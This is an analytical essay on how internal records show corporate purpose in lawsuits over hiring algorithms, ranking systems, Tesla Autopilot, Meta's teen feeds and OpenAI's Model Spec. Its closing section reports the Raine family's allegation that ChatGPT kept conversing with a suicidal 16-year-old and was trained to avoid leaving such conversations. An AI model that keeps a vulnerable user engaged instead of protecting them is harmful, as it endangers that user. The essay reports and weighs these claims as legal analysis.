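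As Strydom (2026) stresses in *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*, the ruling makes Workday a possible agent for what its own AI does, but not for screening on criteria that an employer chose. For example, a hospital that tells the software to reject applicants without a nursing licence is using it much like a spreadsheet.

In a brief of 10 November 2026, Workday described itself more modestly, as "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge", according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). It said that recruiters at each employer decide whom to reject, and that each customer chooses whether to switch on the disputed features. One compares a CV with the job posting, another measures how well an application fits the vacancy, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters to reconsider.

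Workday used its website to persuade employers that the tools would save them work, and its brief to persuade the judge that the employers did the work themselves. Both claims could be true of different customers. The marketing is good evidence of what Workday offered to do, but each employer's settings and logs are better evidence of what that employer accepted. According to Workday, 112 of the employers named in the plaintiffs' declarations had enabled a challenged feature and nearly 500 had not.

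Workday adds that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from both groups of employers. This is a fair reason to doubt that its AI scored everyone who has joined the case, but it is weak evidence that the tools made no difference, because most job applications fail anyway. According to Dayton's BIN 1340 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate*, the plaintiffs cite testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications. A better test would compare how older and younger applicants fared at employers that used the features and at employers that didn't.

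The plaintiffs may be unable to run that test. Workday says the data they obtained contain no ages, and that their expert gave no opinion on causation. Strydom reports that the court refused to order Workday to hand over its customers' applicant data, because the employers own the data, which are stored in separate accounts that Workday is not free to open. The bias audits that Workday withheld as privileged might have supplied some of the missing information.

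### Where the Workday case stands

Lin rejected the claims that Workday intended its tools to discriminate, as Dayton's BIN 1340 reports, but let the disparate impact claims continue. In May 2025 she allowed the age claim to proceed provisionally for applicants aged 40 and over nationwide. Mobley had alleged that the tools reflected employers' biases and relied on biased training data. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that Lin found this adequately described a "unified policy" of using Workday's system to score, sort, rank or screen people. Workday disputes the allegation about training data.

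Two months later the parties argued over HiredScore, a company Workday had bought in 2024. Workday called HiredScore's software a separate product on a separate platform, but Lin held that it was part of Workday's job application platform, according to PPC Land's *Workday faces bigger discrimination lawsuit*. Workday returns to the point in its latest brief, saying that two companies built the disputed features and trained them on different data. The argument is stronger now because the plaintiffs need evidence that the features affected applicants in a common way.

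More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked the court to certify classes for their race, sex, age and disability claims. Workday opposes certification and has asked Lin to break up the group bringing the age claim. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027.

Purpose could also become central to the case again because of a dispute over who can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age law. Lin has ruled that job applicants can bring them as well as employees, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal immediately, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Two federal appeals courts in other parts of the country have ruled that applicants cannot bring these claims. If Workday eventually wins this argument, the plaintiffs would have to prove intent for the federal age claim, and they have so far failed to allege it adequately.

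### Timnit Gebru and YouTube's filters

Black and Hispanic video makers sued Google and YouTube, alleging that YouTube's software restricted their videos and removed advertising from them because of their race. They argued that Google had fired Timnit Gebru, who co-led its Ethical AI team, in December 2020 because she had complained about its "biased filtering and blocking tools". Google said that Gebru had resigned. Her dispute with the company had centred on a research paper about the risks of large language models, and the claimants had nothing linking her departure to YouTube's software.

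In *Newman v. Google LLC*, a 2021 order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Judge Lucy Koh rejected the argument for several reasons. She could not rely on it because the plaintiffs had raised it in a brief and not in their complaint. Even if she could, they had not described the bias Gebru had complained about, shown that it affected them, or alleged that YouTube used the tools in question.

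Koh treated a supposed admission with similar caution. The plaintiffs said that YouTube staff had told a group of video makers in 2017 that the filtering algorithm targeted minority users. YouTube disputed this, but Koh had to assume it was true at that stage. She noted that even in the plaintiffs' account, the staff had described an error in the algorithm, not an attempt to discriminate. The algorithm's results did not help the plaintiffs much either, since 169 of one plaintiff's 178 videos were still available in the restricted setting.

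The plaintiffs dropped their claim of intentional discrimination and argued instead that YouTube had broken a promise to apply its rules to everyone equally. Judge Vince Chhabria dismissed the case for good in the same court's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss the Fifth Amended Complaint* (2023). He thought it plausible in general that such an algorithm could discriminate by race, but the plaintiffs had compared only 32 of their videos with 58 others, and the videos in many of the pairs had little in common. He also found the 2017 statements too old, because he considered four years "an eternity" in machine learning.

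Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, use Koh's ruling to show how a lack of documentation blocks people from challenging an algorithm. YouTube had no duty to publish how its filters worked, so outsiders could hardly show which tools it shared with Google. This is a fair point, and the plaintiffs never reached discovery, where they could have asked for that information. Koh was still right about the evidence in front of her. Gebru's departure might be evidence of how Google treated critics, but linking it to YouTube's filters would have required another document, such as a memo in which Gebru criticised a model that YouTube used.

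### Can algorithms make discrimination easier to prove?

*Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein, 2018) is much more hopeful. It starts with how hard it is to prove that a person discriminated. A manager who rejects a woman can say she wasn't a good fit, and may sincerely believe it, and nobody can rerun the decision with a man's name on the CV.

With an algorithm, they argue, people have to choose the outcome it predicts, the inputs it may use and the data that train it, and these choices can leave a record. An investigator can examine each choice and then test the finished program by changing one fact at a time. They claim that outsiders can test a complicated model, though not necessarily understand it by reading its code, and that discrimination becomes easier to detect if the law makes companies keep the necessary records.

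Suppose the homeware shop uses a program to screen applicants for warehouse jobs. The owners want reliable packers, and the engineers train the program to predict who will stay for a year. Its inputs include career breaks but not sex. The program rejects every applicant who has had a long break and passes everyone else. Of the 100 men and 100 women who apply, 10 men and 30 women have had a long break, so it passes 90% of the men and 70% of the women.

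If an expert changes only the sex on an application, the outcome does not change. The career break is a **proxy**, an input that carries information about a protected trait. Binkyte and colleagues separate the direct effect of a trait from its total effect, which includes effects through other variables. Here the direct effect of being a woman is zero, but if sex explains the difference in career breaks, the total effect is 20 percentage points.

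They also propose comparing decisions made with the algorithm to decisions made without it. If the shop's old manager had passed 85% of the men and 75% of the women, the gap would have been 10 points, so the program doubled it. This comparison helps decide whether the shop should be held responsible for using the program, but it doesn't show why the shop used career breaks.

That reason matters under the law on proxies. In *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993), a company fired a 62-year-old man a few weeks before his pension rights became permanent. The Supreme Court held that acting on years of service differs from acting on age, even though the two tend to go together. But it recognised that an employer might assume pension status and age are linked and use one as a stand-in for the other, which would be age discrimination.

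The shop's experiment reports could show which kind of case it is. Suppose a data scientist removes career breaks from the model, and its accuracy falls from 71% to 70% while the gap between men and women nearly disappears, but the owners decide to keep career breaks in. If they wrote that they needed the extra accuracy, they probably acted in spite of the effect on women. If they wrote that they wanted fewer staff taking maternity leave, they acted because of it. The program would be identical in both cases, so testing its outputs could not reveal the owners' reason.

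Missing records are a bigger problem for the argument, as its own condition implies. Metcalf and colleagues point out that developers decide what to document and may prefer not to know about harms, since a company that knows of a danger can be liable for ignoring it. Earnest's alleged failure to test is consistent with that concern. Records can also be split between companies. In the Workday case, the vendor has the model and its training records, while hundreds of employers have the applicant records and the results, so neither has the complete record that Kleinberg and his co-authors imagined.

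The argument is also weaker when an employer screens applicants with a general-purpose language model. The developer trained the model on large amounts of text for many uses, so its training objective and data offer little evidence of why the employer rejected a particular applicant. An expert can still change the name on a CV and run it again to see whether the result changes, but the recorded human choices are now mostly the employer's instructions and its decision to trust the model's answer.

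Kleinberg and his co-authors are more convincing about unequal treatment and unequal results than about purpose. A saved model is much easier to test than a manager's memory, but a claimant who wants to learn why people chose an input still needs their notes, messages and test reports.

### The federal retreat from disparate impact

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, directing federal agencies to give enforcement of disparate impact liability the lowest priority the law allows. The EEOC then moved to close its remaining disparate impact charges by the end of September. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate impact rules for organisations that receive federal money. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that the federal government went further in a June 2026 memo, arguing that disparate impact enforcement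 contradicts Title VII, the main federal law on employment discrimination.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, so people such as Mobley can still sue. But they have lost a powerful ally in the EEOC, which can demand an employer's records before anyone goes to court and which filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) notes that even before the order, the agency had not sued an employer over its use of AI. That is right only if iTutorGroup's age limit doesn't count as AI, which seems reasonable because the rule was just two age cutoffs.

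Evidence of purpose now matters more, mainly because federal agencies have little interest in cases without it. They could still bring a case like iTutorGroup's, which alleged a rule explicitly based on age. They would be unlikely to bring one over a lender's use of a college's default rate or a tenant score that ignores housing vouchers, unless a message showed that the company wanted the unequal results. Private claimants can still rely on unequal results, but they may have to pay for experts and obtain the data without an agency's help.

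Several states have moved the other way:

- **Massachusetts** used its own powers against Earnest three months after the order.
- **New Jersey** adopted detailed disparate impact rules in December 2025 that cover automated hiring tools.
- **Illinois** has prohibited employers since January 2026 from using AI that has the effect of discriminating, whatever they intended. It also bans the use of zip codes as a proxy for protected groups.
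- **Connecticut** has barred employers since October 2026 from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, according to Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*. That removes an excuse but does not by itself make unequal results unlawful.

California law may apply most widely because so many software companies are based there. According to Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, Judge Lin let claims under the state's employment discrimination law proceed in June 2026 because Workday allegedly designs, develops and operates its screening tools from its California headquarters. If that reasoning holds, records of where engineers built a tool could help people in other states rely on California law.

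California's rules on automated hiring, in force since October 2025, also deal with part of the missing-records problem. Employers must keep data from these systems for four years. A court can consider an employer's bias tests, how good they were and what the employer did about the results, as well as a lack of testing.

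## Consumer protection cases about feeds, rankings and product claims

Lawyers in consumer protection cases use a company's documents in two ways. They may compare a public claim with code, training data or test results to show that the claim was false. Or they may search internal records for evidence that the company intended a harmful feature, or knew about the harm and kept the feature anyway. Falsity is easier to prove because the claimant doesn't have to show what anyone at the company wanted.

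### Trivago's best price

The German company Trivago runs a website that compares hotel prices from different booking sites. It told Australians in television advertisements that the site would help them find the best price for a room. The Australian Competition and Consumer Commission sued, and in January 2020 Justice Mark Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia held that Trivago had misled consumers.

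For each hotel, Trivago's website displayed one offer more prominently than the rest. Booking sites paid Trivago a fee whenever a user clicked on one of their offers, and the ranking algorithm gave significant weight to that fee as well as to the price. If, for example, an algorithm subtracted one point for every dollar of the room price and added 20 points for every dollar of the fee, a $180 room with a 50-cent fee would score −170, and the same room at $195 with a $1.50 fee would score −165. The more expensive offer would take the top position because the booking site would pay Trivago a dollar more per click.

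Computer scientists gave expert evidence about how Trivago's algorithm worked. The company's own data showed that in 66.8% of listings, the offer in the top position was more expensive than another available offer. That figure doesn't show how much more those offers cost, or whether some included a free breakfast. But Trivago had advertised that it searched for the best price, and a user who trusted the top offer would often have paid more than necessary. The judge also found that Trivago had made some offers look like bargains by comparing the price of a standard room with that of a luxury room in the same hotel.

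Trivago's liability did not depend on whether it meant to mislead anyone. The advertisements would be untrue even if Trivago had a good reason for the fee's weight in its formula. It could have argued, for example, that a high fee was a sign of an attractive offer because booking sites pay more for clicks that lead to bookings. An internal note explaining the fee's weight could still have affected the penalty, since Australian judges consider whether a company broke the law deliberately. Trivago lost its appeal in November 2020, and in April 2022 the court ordered it to pay A$44.7 million.

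### Workado's 98%

In April 2025 the FTC accused Workado, an Arizona company, of exaggerating the accuracy of a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate. The FTC alleged that independent testing had put its accuracy on general-purpose text at 53%, slightly above the 50% expected from a coin toss.

Workado also told customers that it had developed the tool using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. According to the FTC, the developers had trained or fine-tuned the model to classify only academic writing. Training records can contradict a claim about accuracy and suggest how the mistake arose, because a detector may do well on academic papers and badly on everything else.

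The same records could help show what Workado knew, which the FTC didn't have to establish. If its staff had tested the product only on academic papers and the marketing department had left out that detail, the company was careless, but if they had seen a result like 53% and kept the slogan, they knew it was false. Workado settled, so no court decided which was true or whether the test was sound. The FTC's order, made final in August 2025, requires the company to have reliable evidence for its accuracy claims and to keep that evidence.

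### Elon Musk's statements about Autopilot

An executive's public statements can also help show that a product was dangerous, because they may lead people to rely on it more than they should. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

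Benavides's family and Angulo sued Tesla. Before the trial, Judge Beth Bloom rejected a claim for negligent misrepresentation, but she let a jury decide whether Autopilot was defectively designed and whether Tesla had failed to warn drivers about its limits. The plaintiffs relied partly on Musk's 2016 statement that Teslas could already drive autonomously "with greater safety than a person". McGee testified that he had trusted the technology too much.

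Musk's remark is good evidence of what Tesla wanted the public to believe, but weaker evidence of what its engineers had built. The owner's manual is better evidence of the design. There, Tesla told drivers that Autopilot's steering feature was for controlled-access highways, but the software let them switch it on elsewhere, including on the road where McGee crashed. The manual and the software suggest that Tesla knew about a limit and chose not to enforce it, but not that it wanted anyone to crash.

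Tesla answered that it had warned drivers to pay attention, and that McGee had overridden the car's automatic speed control by keeping his foot on the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury put the harm at $129 million and held Tesla responsible for 33% of it, or about $42.6 million. It added $200 million in punitive damages, which Florida law allows for gross negligence as well as intentional misconduct. In February 2026 Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, leaving Tesla to pursue its appeal in the Eleventh Circuit.

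### How a feed ranks posts by engagement

Many more internal documents have come out of the lawsuits against Meta over children's use of Instagram and Facebook. To understand them, it helps to know how a feed ranks posts. When a teenager opens the app, a program gathers posts she might see and predicts what she will do with each one. It multiplies each prediction by a weight the engineers chose, adds up the results for each post and shows the post with the highest score first. For example, with invented numbers, a like might be worth 10 points, a share 30 and each second of viewing 0.1.

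| Prediction | Friend's photo | Makeover video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a like | 12%, worth 1.2 | 4%, worth 0.4 |
| Chance of a share | 1%, worth 0.3 | 2%, worth 0.6 |
| Expected viewing | 5 seconds, worth 0.5 | 30 seconds, worth 3.0 |
| Score | 2.0 | 4.0 |

The program puts the video at the top. If the engineers gave no points for viewing time, the photo would rank higher, by 1.5 to 1.0. The program records what the teenager does next and uses this to improve its predictions. The formula doesn't measure whether she feels worse afterwards, although the engineers could add a penalty for posts likely to upset her.

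Other features affect how long she stays. Infinite scroll keeps adding posts so she never reaches the end of the page, autoplay starts the next video, and notifications bring her back after she leaves.

### Holding attention, knowing about harm and wanting it

People often confuse three claims about feeds. A feed is **designed to hold attention** if its developers wanted people to come back often or stay longer. It is **known to harm** if people at the company knew it was hurting some users. It is **designed to harm** only if the developers wanted users to suffer, or chose a feature because it made them suffer.

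Tennessee's attorney general, Jonathan Skrmetti, said in NewsChannel 5's *Largest Big Tech settlement in Tennessee* that documents showed Meta was aware its product, "which was designed to be addictive", was badly affecting children's mental health. "Designed to be addictive" is ambiguous. It could mean that Meta wanted teenagers to use Instagram a lot, which adds little to "designed to hold attention". It could also mean that Meta wanted them to keep using it while they were trying to stop. In that case, their loss of control was part of the plan, which comes close to "designed to harm". A document about increasing use can prove the first meaning without proving the second.

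### What Meta's records support

The first four rows of the table come from PPC Land's *Meta faces $567 million abatement order over teen harm in New Mexico* (2026), which describes the internal documents that a New Mexico judge relied on. The fifth comes from *Measuring Risk*, a Knight-Georgetown Institute report that compares documents from US lawsuits with what platforms tell European regulators. The study title in the last row comes from the states' opening statement in a later trial, reported in the Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026).

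| Record | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation, May 2020: approval and acceptance are "huge rewards for teens", and fewer notifications lead to fewer sessions and less time | Designed to hold attention | Whether anyone kept a notification for this reason |
| Test, June 2019: 26% of the people Meta recommended to "Groomers" were teenagers | Known to harm | What the engineers changed afterwards |
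| Chat, October 2020: People You May Know caused 80% of "violating adult/minor connections" | Known to harm | Whether a safer version was available |
| Presentation, August 2022: 18.3% of Instagram's weekly teenage users showed behaviours associated with problematic use | Known to harm, if Instagram caused the behaviours | How far it did cause them |
| Forecast that 99% of teenagers would not opt in to "take a break" reminders | Known that a safeguard would reach few people | Why Meta made the reminders optional |
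| Study entitled "The young ones are the best ones" | Designed to attract young users | What they were "best" at |

PPC Land's label for the New Mexico documents, "intent evidence", fits the May 2020 presentation much better than the others, which are mainly evidence of what Meta knew. None of the records in the table supports the claim that Meta designed its products to harm children.

The 26% figure also needs to be compared with the share of teenagers among everyone the program recommended. If that share was also 26%, the program was recommending teenagers to groomers at the same rate as to users in general, whereas a share of 10% would mean it was steering groomers towards teenagers. The difference matters for understanding what the program had learned, but less for what Meta knew, since recommending any teenager to a likely groomer is dangerous. The October 2020 chat is more useful to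 an engineer because the writer named the feature responsible.

The evidence in the states' federal case included an email about growth targets, in which Meta's chief financial officer asked for updates on goals for teenagers. One goal was to reach millions of teenage users. A senior executive's request is more direct evidence of the company's purpose than the title of a research study, and it supports describing the platforms as "designed to attract and keep teenagers". Meta's data also showed that millions of teenagers used its platforms between midnight and 4 a.m. each week, but that is an effect, and the email doesn't show that anyone intended it.

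Meta disputed even the claim about holding attention. Instagram's top data scientist told a Tennessee jury that the goal was to increase teenagers' "sessions", not their total time on the app, according to Law360's *Instagram Wants Teen 'Sessions,' Not Time, Tenn. Jury Told*. He admitted that time had also been rising. The two measures differ but are hard to separate in practice. A teenager who opens Instagram ten times a day for six minutes each time spends an hour there. If notifications raise that to twelve visits of the same length, she spends 72 minutes. The May 2020 presentation described the same link in reverse, so people at Meta knew that a goal for sessions would tend to affect time too.

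### Meta's reply

Meta has long accused its opponents of cherry-picking lines from its research. In the Oakland trial, its lawyer Paul Schmidt argued that much of the states' case was government lawyers saying they would have improved the products "a little differently". Law360's *'Profits Won'* reports that Meta defended its safety practices as best-in-class.

The complaint about selective quotation has some merit, because a company that employs many safety researchers to find problems will have plenty of alarming documents. The complaint is strongest for quotations like "The young ones are the best ones", which could have several meanings. It is weaker for the 80% figure, because context could change what Meta should have done about it but would probably not make the figure harmless.

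Meta's safety work is good evidence against the claim that its products were "designed to harm", because a company that wanted to hurt teenagers would have little reason to pay people to protect them. In Tennessee, a former executive who had overseen responsible innovation testified that Meta's employees generally meant well about users' safety. But the same work makes it harder for Meta to deny that it knew about the harm, and a company can do such work while still wanting to hold users' attention.

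The Instagram executive in charge of the algorithm also testified that protecting children protects Meta's profits, according to Law360's *Instagram Algorithm Czar Tells Jury Safety Helps Profits*. That is plausible in the long run, since parents may abandon an app they don't trust. It is less persuasive for a notification that increases use this week and makes some teenagers lose an hour's sleep. The best evidence of Meta's priorities would be its decisions when safety and engagement conflicted.

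Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director who later returned as a contractor, told the Oakland jury that engineers had "very good ideas" for reducing young users' exposure to content about eating disorders, but that little was left of them after review. In Tennessee, the former responsible innovation executive testified that Mark Zuckerberg had dismissed her concerns about filters that imitate cosmetic surgery, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. If she is right, Meta's most senior executive had heard the warning before he made his choice. Her testimony supports "known to harm", or at least known to carry a risk. It would support "designed to harm" only if he had wanted the filters to make teenagers unhappy with their faces.

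The forecast about "take a break" reminders weakens Meta's argument from its safety tools. The Knight-Georgetown Institute reports that the forecast was accurate and that fewer than 2% of minors often used tools such as screen-time limits. If Meta had turned the reminders on for everyone, the 99% of teenagers who ignore an optional reminder would have had to choose to turn them off. Meta may have made the reminders optional out of respect for users' choices. But it predicted that almost nobody would use them, so they aren't strong evidence that it was trying to reduce teenagers' use.

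Meta also disputes the word "addiction". Law360's *Meta Exec Can't 'Rule Out' Addiction But Doubts It, Jury Told* reports that a Meta safety executive told the Tennessee jury she couldn't "rule out" addiction to Instagram but believed there was evidence only of "problematic use". The medical disagreement over the term is real, and an engineer who called the app addictive in a chat was not making a diagnosis. But Meta could know that teenagers were struggling to control their use without knowing whether a doctor would call it addiction.

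### The Los Angeles verdict

The first of these cases to reach a jury verdict in Los Angeles concerned a young woman who had used YouTube and Instagram compulsively as a child and said she developed depression and anxiety. In March 2026 the jury found Meta and Google, which owns YouTube, liable. It awarded her $3 million in compensation and assigned 70% of the harm to Meta, according to The Next Web's *Meta settles bellwether Kentucky case, ending first school-district trial*. The jury also awarded $3 million in punitive damages, split in the same proportion.

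Meta had blamed the plaintiff's difficult home life. Her lawyer, Mark Lanier, responded with a Meta study called Project MYST, according to Overturned's *Meta to Make Platform Changes and Pay Nearly $1 Billion*. The study linked adverse events in children's lives with less control over their social media use, so Lanier could argue that the plaintiff's troubles at home were a reason for Meta to take more care. The study is evidence that Meta knew which children were vulnerable, but a link found in a survey can't show whether Instagram made their lives worse or unhappy children used it more.

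The jury's main finding was negligence, which requires no intention to harm. For punitive damages, California law also requires a finding of malice, oppression or fraud, and "malice" includes despicable conduct in conscious disregard of other people's safety. The verdict is therefore consistent with "known to harm", but it is not a finding that Meta or Google wanted to make a child ill. The Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said that the evidence showed how companies "knowingly engineered" products with features such as infinite scroll. They certainly built infinite scroll knowingly, but that establishes only that they chose the feature.

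### The New Mexico verdict and ruling

New Mexico's attorney general sued Meta in 2023. The case combined both uses of documents, because the state argued that Meta had made false statements about safety and that its products endangered the public. The New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) states that a jury heard the first part between 2 February and 24 March and a judge heard the second in May.

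The jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, a total of $375 million. The Washington Examiner's *Meta ordered to pay $375 million for harming children in New Mexico* reports that the state had asked for at least $2 billion and that the jury found the violations to be knowing. PBS News' *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* goes further, describing the verdict as a finding that Meta "knowingly harmed" children's mental health and concealed what it knew.

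In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) more cautiously calls this part of the case "a basic deception claim" about Meta's failure to disclose risks accurately. On that reading, the internal studies mattered because they contradicted what Meta was telling parents, much as Trivago's data contradicted its advertisements. The studies could support a deception claim even if Meta sincerely regretted the risks. Meta replied that it had "been transparent about the challenges" of removing harmful content and people, according to WNYC's *Court orders Instagram and Facebook's Meta to pay $567M*.

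In August, Chief Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Instagram and Facebook were a public nuisance, an unreasonable interference with a right that everyone shares. He found that New Mexico had proved both the statutory version of this claim, which requires the defendant to know what it is doing, and the older common-law version, which does not. His ruling is stronger evidence of what Meta knew than the jury's verdict because he had to give written reasons, although an appeals court could still disagree with them.

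Meta had suggested comparing its platforms to a factory. Biedscheid accepted the comparison and treated the psychological harm and sexual exploitation of children as the factory's pollution. A factory owner usually doesn't want pollution but may know about it and keep the machines running. The comparison therefore fits "known to harm" but doesn't support "designed to harm". Even the state's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, referred to Meta's knowledge when he said it had built products "it knew would fuel addiction", in the New Mexico Department of Justice's *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026).

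Judge Biedscheid relied on an expert's analysis of state survey data to determine how much harm the platforms had caused, because the internal documents could not establish this. The expert estimated that, among children aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern, 21% would have had none without social media. That estimate covers every social network, so the judge reduced Meta's payment to reflect its share of the market. He ordered Meta to put $567 million into a five-year fund, mostly for treatment.

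For New Mexico users under 18, he also ordered Meta to stop most notifications at night and during school hours, hide like counts unless a parent agrees to show them, and limit use of its two platforms to 90 hours a month. He refused to order changes to recommendation algorithms, infinite scroll or autoplay, although he accepted that such features were "highly rewarding psychologically and neurochemically" for adolescents. Hendrix (2026), in *New Mexico Court Orders Meta to Establish $567 Million Fund*, quotes his explanation that legislatures and government agencies should regulate features used across the industry. Ordering such changes could also have put Meta at an unreasonable disadvantage and conflicted with the First Amendment and Section 230.

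A judge can find that a feature contributes to harm without ordering any change to it. Meta plans to appeal, and the five-year period will pause during the appeal if the company posts a bond.

### The Tennessee and Oakland trials

Two more trials were under way that month. Tennessee had sued Meta in state court, where a Nashville jury heard opening statements on 27 July. According to Law360's *Meta Left Users In Dark About Danger, Tenn. AG Tells Jury*, the state argued that Meta's research had revealed harm to teenagers but that the public "warning never came". For that claim, the state must prove what Meta knew and what it told the public, but not why it built Instagram as it did.

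California, Colorado, Kentucky and New Jersey went to trial together in federal court in Oakland on 18 August, before Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers. Their suit made all of these arguments and also alleged that Meta had illegally collected data from children under 13. Megan O'Neill, a lawyer for California, told the eight jurors that Meta had designed its apps to "hook the users" and hold them as long as possible. She said that Meta had studied how children seek rewards and struggle to control their impulses, and discussed how Instagram could respond to those traits.

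Such discussions could have been the most important evidence about purpose. If a designer wrote that teenagers have trouble stopping and proposed autoplay for that reason, the document would connect a known weakness to a specific feature and support the stronger meaning of "designed to be addictive". If the designer proposed a reminder to stop, the same research would support Meta's account. O'Neill's description was a lawyer's summary, and the jury never got to decide which kind of discussion it described.

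### The $17 billion settlement

On 26 August Meta settled with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. Gonzalez Rogers approved the deal the same day after raising concerns about Meta's handling of attorney-client privilege, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. The Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026) notes that Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, had just begun to testify and Zuckerberg had not yet appeared.

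The settlement also ended the Tennessee trial after four weeks, without a verdict. CVN's video archive of the trial, *State of Tennessee v. META Platforms Inc., et al* (2026), lists the outcome as "Settled". Tennessee will receive $751.9 million, according to Baker Donelson's *$17 Billion and Counting*. New Mexico is not part of the deal, so its judgment stands separately.

Meta agreed to pay up to $17.1 billion but admitted no wrongdoing. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) explains that Meta guaranteed about $12 billion and that the rest depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap accepting similar obligations. Meta had a strong reason to settle whether or not the states' claims were true. In a court filing, it had said that penalties in the Oakland case could reach $1.4 trillion, though legal experts thought that unlikely, if not impossible.

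The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) lists the main changes for users under 18:

- a daily limit of two hours, which falls to one hour if other platforms accept similar terms
- a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which would expand to 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. on the same condition
- no notifications by default from 10 p.m. to 7 a.m. or during school hours
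- hidden like counts and no cosmetic-surgery filters
- the option of a feed that does not use personal data to choose posts

Only a parent can lift the daily limit or the night-time block. These defaults address the problem Meta had predicted with its optional reminders, because teenagers no longer have to turn the protection on themselves. Teenagers can also turn off autoplay, but infinite scroll remains. As with RealPage's settlement, the terms closely match the states' allegations, and for the same reason they prove nothing about why Meta chose the original design.

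Meta must also stop making misleading statements about its safety features. An independent auditor will have access to its staff, raw data, internal documents and messages, and can report concerns to a committee of attorneys general. The states will apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents may not see the evidence on whether the new limits work. Individuals and school districts can continue their own lawsuits, and a jury in one of them may still have to decide what Meta intended its feeds to do.

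## Frontier labs' own documents as evidence

Engineers choose the weights that rank a feed, so their design notes can show much of what the program will do. A company that trains a frontier AI model, one of the most capable general-purpose systems, has less direct control. It writes down how it wants the model to behave and trains it to behave that way, but the training may produce different behaviour. Some claimants still treat these companies' documents as if the models simply followed them.

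### What a lab writes down

In a **model specification**, a lab sets out how it wants its model to behave. OpenAI calls its version the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls the one for its Claude models a constitution. A model specification mainly states the developer's purpose, but it can also influence the specified objective. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains ChatGPT partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, the company rates them using several reward signals, and an update makes higher-rated answers more likely. When OpenAI chooses those signals, it considers whether answers are correct, safe, consistent with the Model Spec, and liked by users.

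The reward design, meaning the reward signals and their weights, is the specified objective, and labs seldom publish it. Guidelines for human raters come close to stating this objective, because the lab trains the model on answers that the raters write or score.

Other documents are better evidence of learned behaviour and of what the company knew. A **system card** is a report on a model's testing, abilities and risks that a lab publishes with the model. A **launch review** is the internal record of the decision to release the model. A **safety framework** is a lab's commitment to certain tests and safeguards against severe harms. An opponent can compare the framework with the launch review to see whether the lab was as careful as it said it would be.

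Labs also describe their aims to outsiders, in executives' statements and in filings for investors.

### The Raines' reading of the Model Spec

In August 2025 Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT using the GPT-4o model. In October they amended their claim, which their lawyers said changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct and could raise the damages, as Ostrovsky (2025) reported in TIME.

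The new theory rests largely on three versions of OpenAI's rules, quoted in the Raines' *First Amended Complaint* (2025).

| Document | What OpenAI wrote | How the Raines read it |
|---|---|---|
| Guidelines, July 2022 | Refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide |
| Model Spec, May 2024 | Let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support, offer crisis resources and do not "change or quit the conversation" | ChatGPT had to keep the user talking |
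| Model Spec, February 2025 | Handle self-harm under "Take extra care in risky situations", and do not encourage or enable it | OpenAI no longer prohibited the subject |

The Raines argue that the Model Spec supplies the "motivations" behind everything ChatGPT does, and that the 2024 version "reprogrammed" ChatGPT. But a Model Spec isn't a program, and its publication date doesn't show when, or whether, OpenAI changed the model's training. OpenAI published the first one five days before it launched GPT-4o, and said then that it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts came from guidance it had used in training.

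The 2022 guidelines also seem narrower than the Raines suggest, because a teenager who writes that he feels suicidal isn't asking for content that promotes self-harm. But they tell the reader to "still take on a task" and provide a refusal, which sounds like an instruction to people writing or rating training answers. If so, the guidelines are better evidence of how OpenAI trained its earlier models than the Model Spec is of how it trained GPT-4o.

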